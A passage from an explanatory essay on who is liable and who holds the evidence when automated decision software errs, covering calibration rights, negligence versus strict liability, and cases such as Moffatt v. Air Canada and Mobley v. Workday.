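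Green's plan could preserve a worse human process by setting a demanding test for software alone, since agencies don't have to prove that their existing staff decide well. An agency could avoid this by testing both. Officials could also leave legal problems out of what they tell an elected council when seeking its approval, as they did with the ministers who approved Robodebt. Publishing the software's method would help, because outside lawyers could spot such problems. The plan covers only government, so it would not apply to a private employer or insurer.

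His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too general, since hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores. But an agency would find out whether its own reviewers catch errors by running the tests he proposes.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers whether a general right to a human decision would make decisions more accurate, give people a hearing and reasons, treat them as individuals, or prevent wider harm to society. He concludes that none of these aims justifies such a right, and that an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would be a better remedy for most complaints.

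A forecasting tool is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, of the people it gives a 30 percent risk of missing court, about 30 in 100 should miss it. A right to good calibration would have helped the people whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud, perhaps more than a right to a human decision, since many of the findings that involved staff were wrong too.

Calibration is not enough, because a tool that gave every defendant the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. Huq's right would also have to cover the choice of what to predict, as shown by the health-care software that predicted cost instead of illness. The right would still offer little to Judith Sullivan, who complained that nobody had come to see her.

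In practice, someone who is denied a job or a benefit can't test calibration with their own case alone. They would need the results for thousands of other people. Green's approval process would produce some of that evidence in advance, so his proposal and Huq's could support each other.

### Negligence and strict liability

Regulators are the main enforcers of rights and duties, while liability lets a harmed person demand money from the company responsible. Under *negligence*, the person must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the company must pay even if it was careful.

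In an invented example, a maker chooses how much to test its software, and each remaining error does $10,000 of harm. The last three columns show the maker's total cost of testing and compensation if every victim claims.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Errors | Harm | Strict liability | Negligence, if the court expects thorough testing | Negligence, if the court expects basic testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
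| None | $0 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Basic | $200,000 | 60 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Thorough | $400,000 | 30 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Exhaustive | $900,000 | 25 | $250,000 | $1,150,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Under strict liability, the maker's cheapest choice is thorough testing, at $700,000. Under negligence, the maker makes the same choice if the court expects thorough testing, because a maker that tests thoroughly owes no compensation. Thirty errors remain under either rule, but the maker pays for them under strict liability, while the victims pay under negligence.

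If the court expects only basic testing, perhaps because other makers do no more, the maker will do only that and the victims will bear $600,000 of harm. A court that knows little about software testing could easily set the standard too low, which is one argument for strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell gives another in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful company that doesn't have to pay for the harm it still causes has no reason to do less of the harmful activity. If it has to pay, its prices rise and its customers buy less.

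Neither strict liability nor negligence works well if victims seldom claim. If only one in five does, the maker's total cost under strict liability is $200,000 without testing, $320,000 with basic testing and $460,000 with thorough testing, so it does no testing. It also does none under negligence. Strict liability can also discourage operators from using software that is safer than people. An operator that had to pay for all its software's errors but few of its employees' errors might keep the employees even if they made twice as many.

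### Who pays under current law

Operators have had little success in blaming their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Moffatt had to prove that the chatbot had misled him and that he had reasonably relied on it, and a screenshot helped him do so. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims ruling, and an operator could try to prevent such claims by warning customers not to rely on its chatbot.

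*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the maker of hiring software can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. American employment law mainly covers employers, but in 2024 a federal judge allowed him to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. In 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

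Mobley can win the age claim without proving that Workday intended to discriminate, if he shows that its software disproportionately rejected older applicants without a good enough reason. To show that, he needs Workday's data. A maker whose software only applied criteria chosen by each employer would have a stronger defence, because it would not be making the employer's choices for it.

Contracts can also shift liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found that large technology companies are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often weaker and less able to prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent it. The maker is usually best placed to prevent harm from a flaw in the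 software, while the operator is best placed to prevent harm from a target that forbids staff to depart from the software's estimates.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it harder for makers to avoid paying for physical harm. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. The claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Someone who loses a job, a loan or a benefit because of faulty software can't use it to claim the lost money. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

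The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer, because it requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car drives. Prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat with offences such as careless driving while the car is driving itself. The driver loses this protection if they don't take over in time when the car signals them to, so disputes are likely to depend on the car's record of the handover. Under an earlier law, someone injured by such a car can claim from its insurer without proving that anyone was at fault, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. The Act would not have helped George McGee, because he had to supervise his Tesla's driving. The government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

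The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in general. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would cover an AI agent that breaks into somebody's computer, but it may not cover software that refuses a patient's claim as the insurer intended.

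### Who has the evidence

All of these laws depend on records, and the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't have them. SCHUFA's customers could not explain its scores. In Arkansas, a nurse could not tell Tammy Dobbs why the software had cut her hours of care. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils in *AI in local decision making* that they may struggle to defend a decision in court if they can't explain the source or quality of key data.

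Some people affected by automated decisions have used data protection law to obtain records themselves. Uber drivers requested their data under the GDPR to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, by the German news site netzpolitik.org. It also reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken workers' data rights.

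Different records answer different questions, and no single organisation usually holds them all.

| Record | What it would show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts the software used about the person | Whether they were correct | Operator |
| The version of the software and its output | What it predicted or recommended | Maker, sometimes operator |
| How the output changes when one fact changes | Which fact decided the case | Maker |
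| What the reviewer opened, for how long, and why they agreed | Whether a person judged the case | Operator, or maker if it employs the reviewer |
| Outcomes and successful appeals across all cases | Whether the same error affects other people | Split between them |

An operator could require the maker to supply its share of these records as a condition of buying the software. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Frances Walter waited more than a year for a judge to rule, so an operator should keep them at least until every deadline to appeal has passed.

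Logs are no use to someone who doesn't know that software was involved. The notice of a decision should therefore disclose that software was used, list the facts that mattered most and explain how to correct them. Walter, for example, could then have used her own medical notes to challenge the software's estimate. An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and can change it. If stopping a payment would cause serious harm, the operator could keep paying until the appeal ends. Walter would then not have had to spend her savings, though the operator would sometimes pay for care that the patient didn't need.

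Individual appeals can leave a faulty rule in place, as they did with Robodebt. Operators should therefore have to report successful appeals to a regulator, grouped by cause, so that a hundred wins on the same point would prompt a review of everyone else's case. Regular testing would catch errors that nobody appeals. The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to check for bias every month, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

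The Product Liability Directive's presumption against makers that withhold evidence could be a model for making operators keep such records. Under a similar rule for decisions, courts could presume that no person had judged a case unless the operator could show what its reviewer did. The lender in the earlier example would then gain nothing from having a clerk sign a refusal every ten seconds, because its own log would show that the decision was automated.
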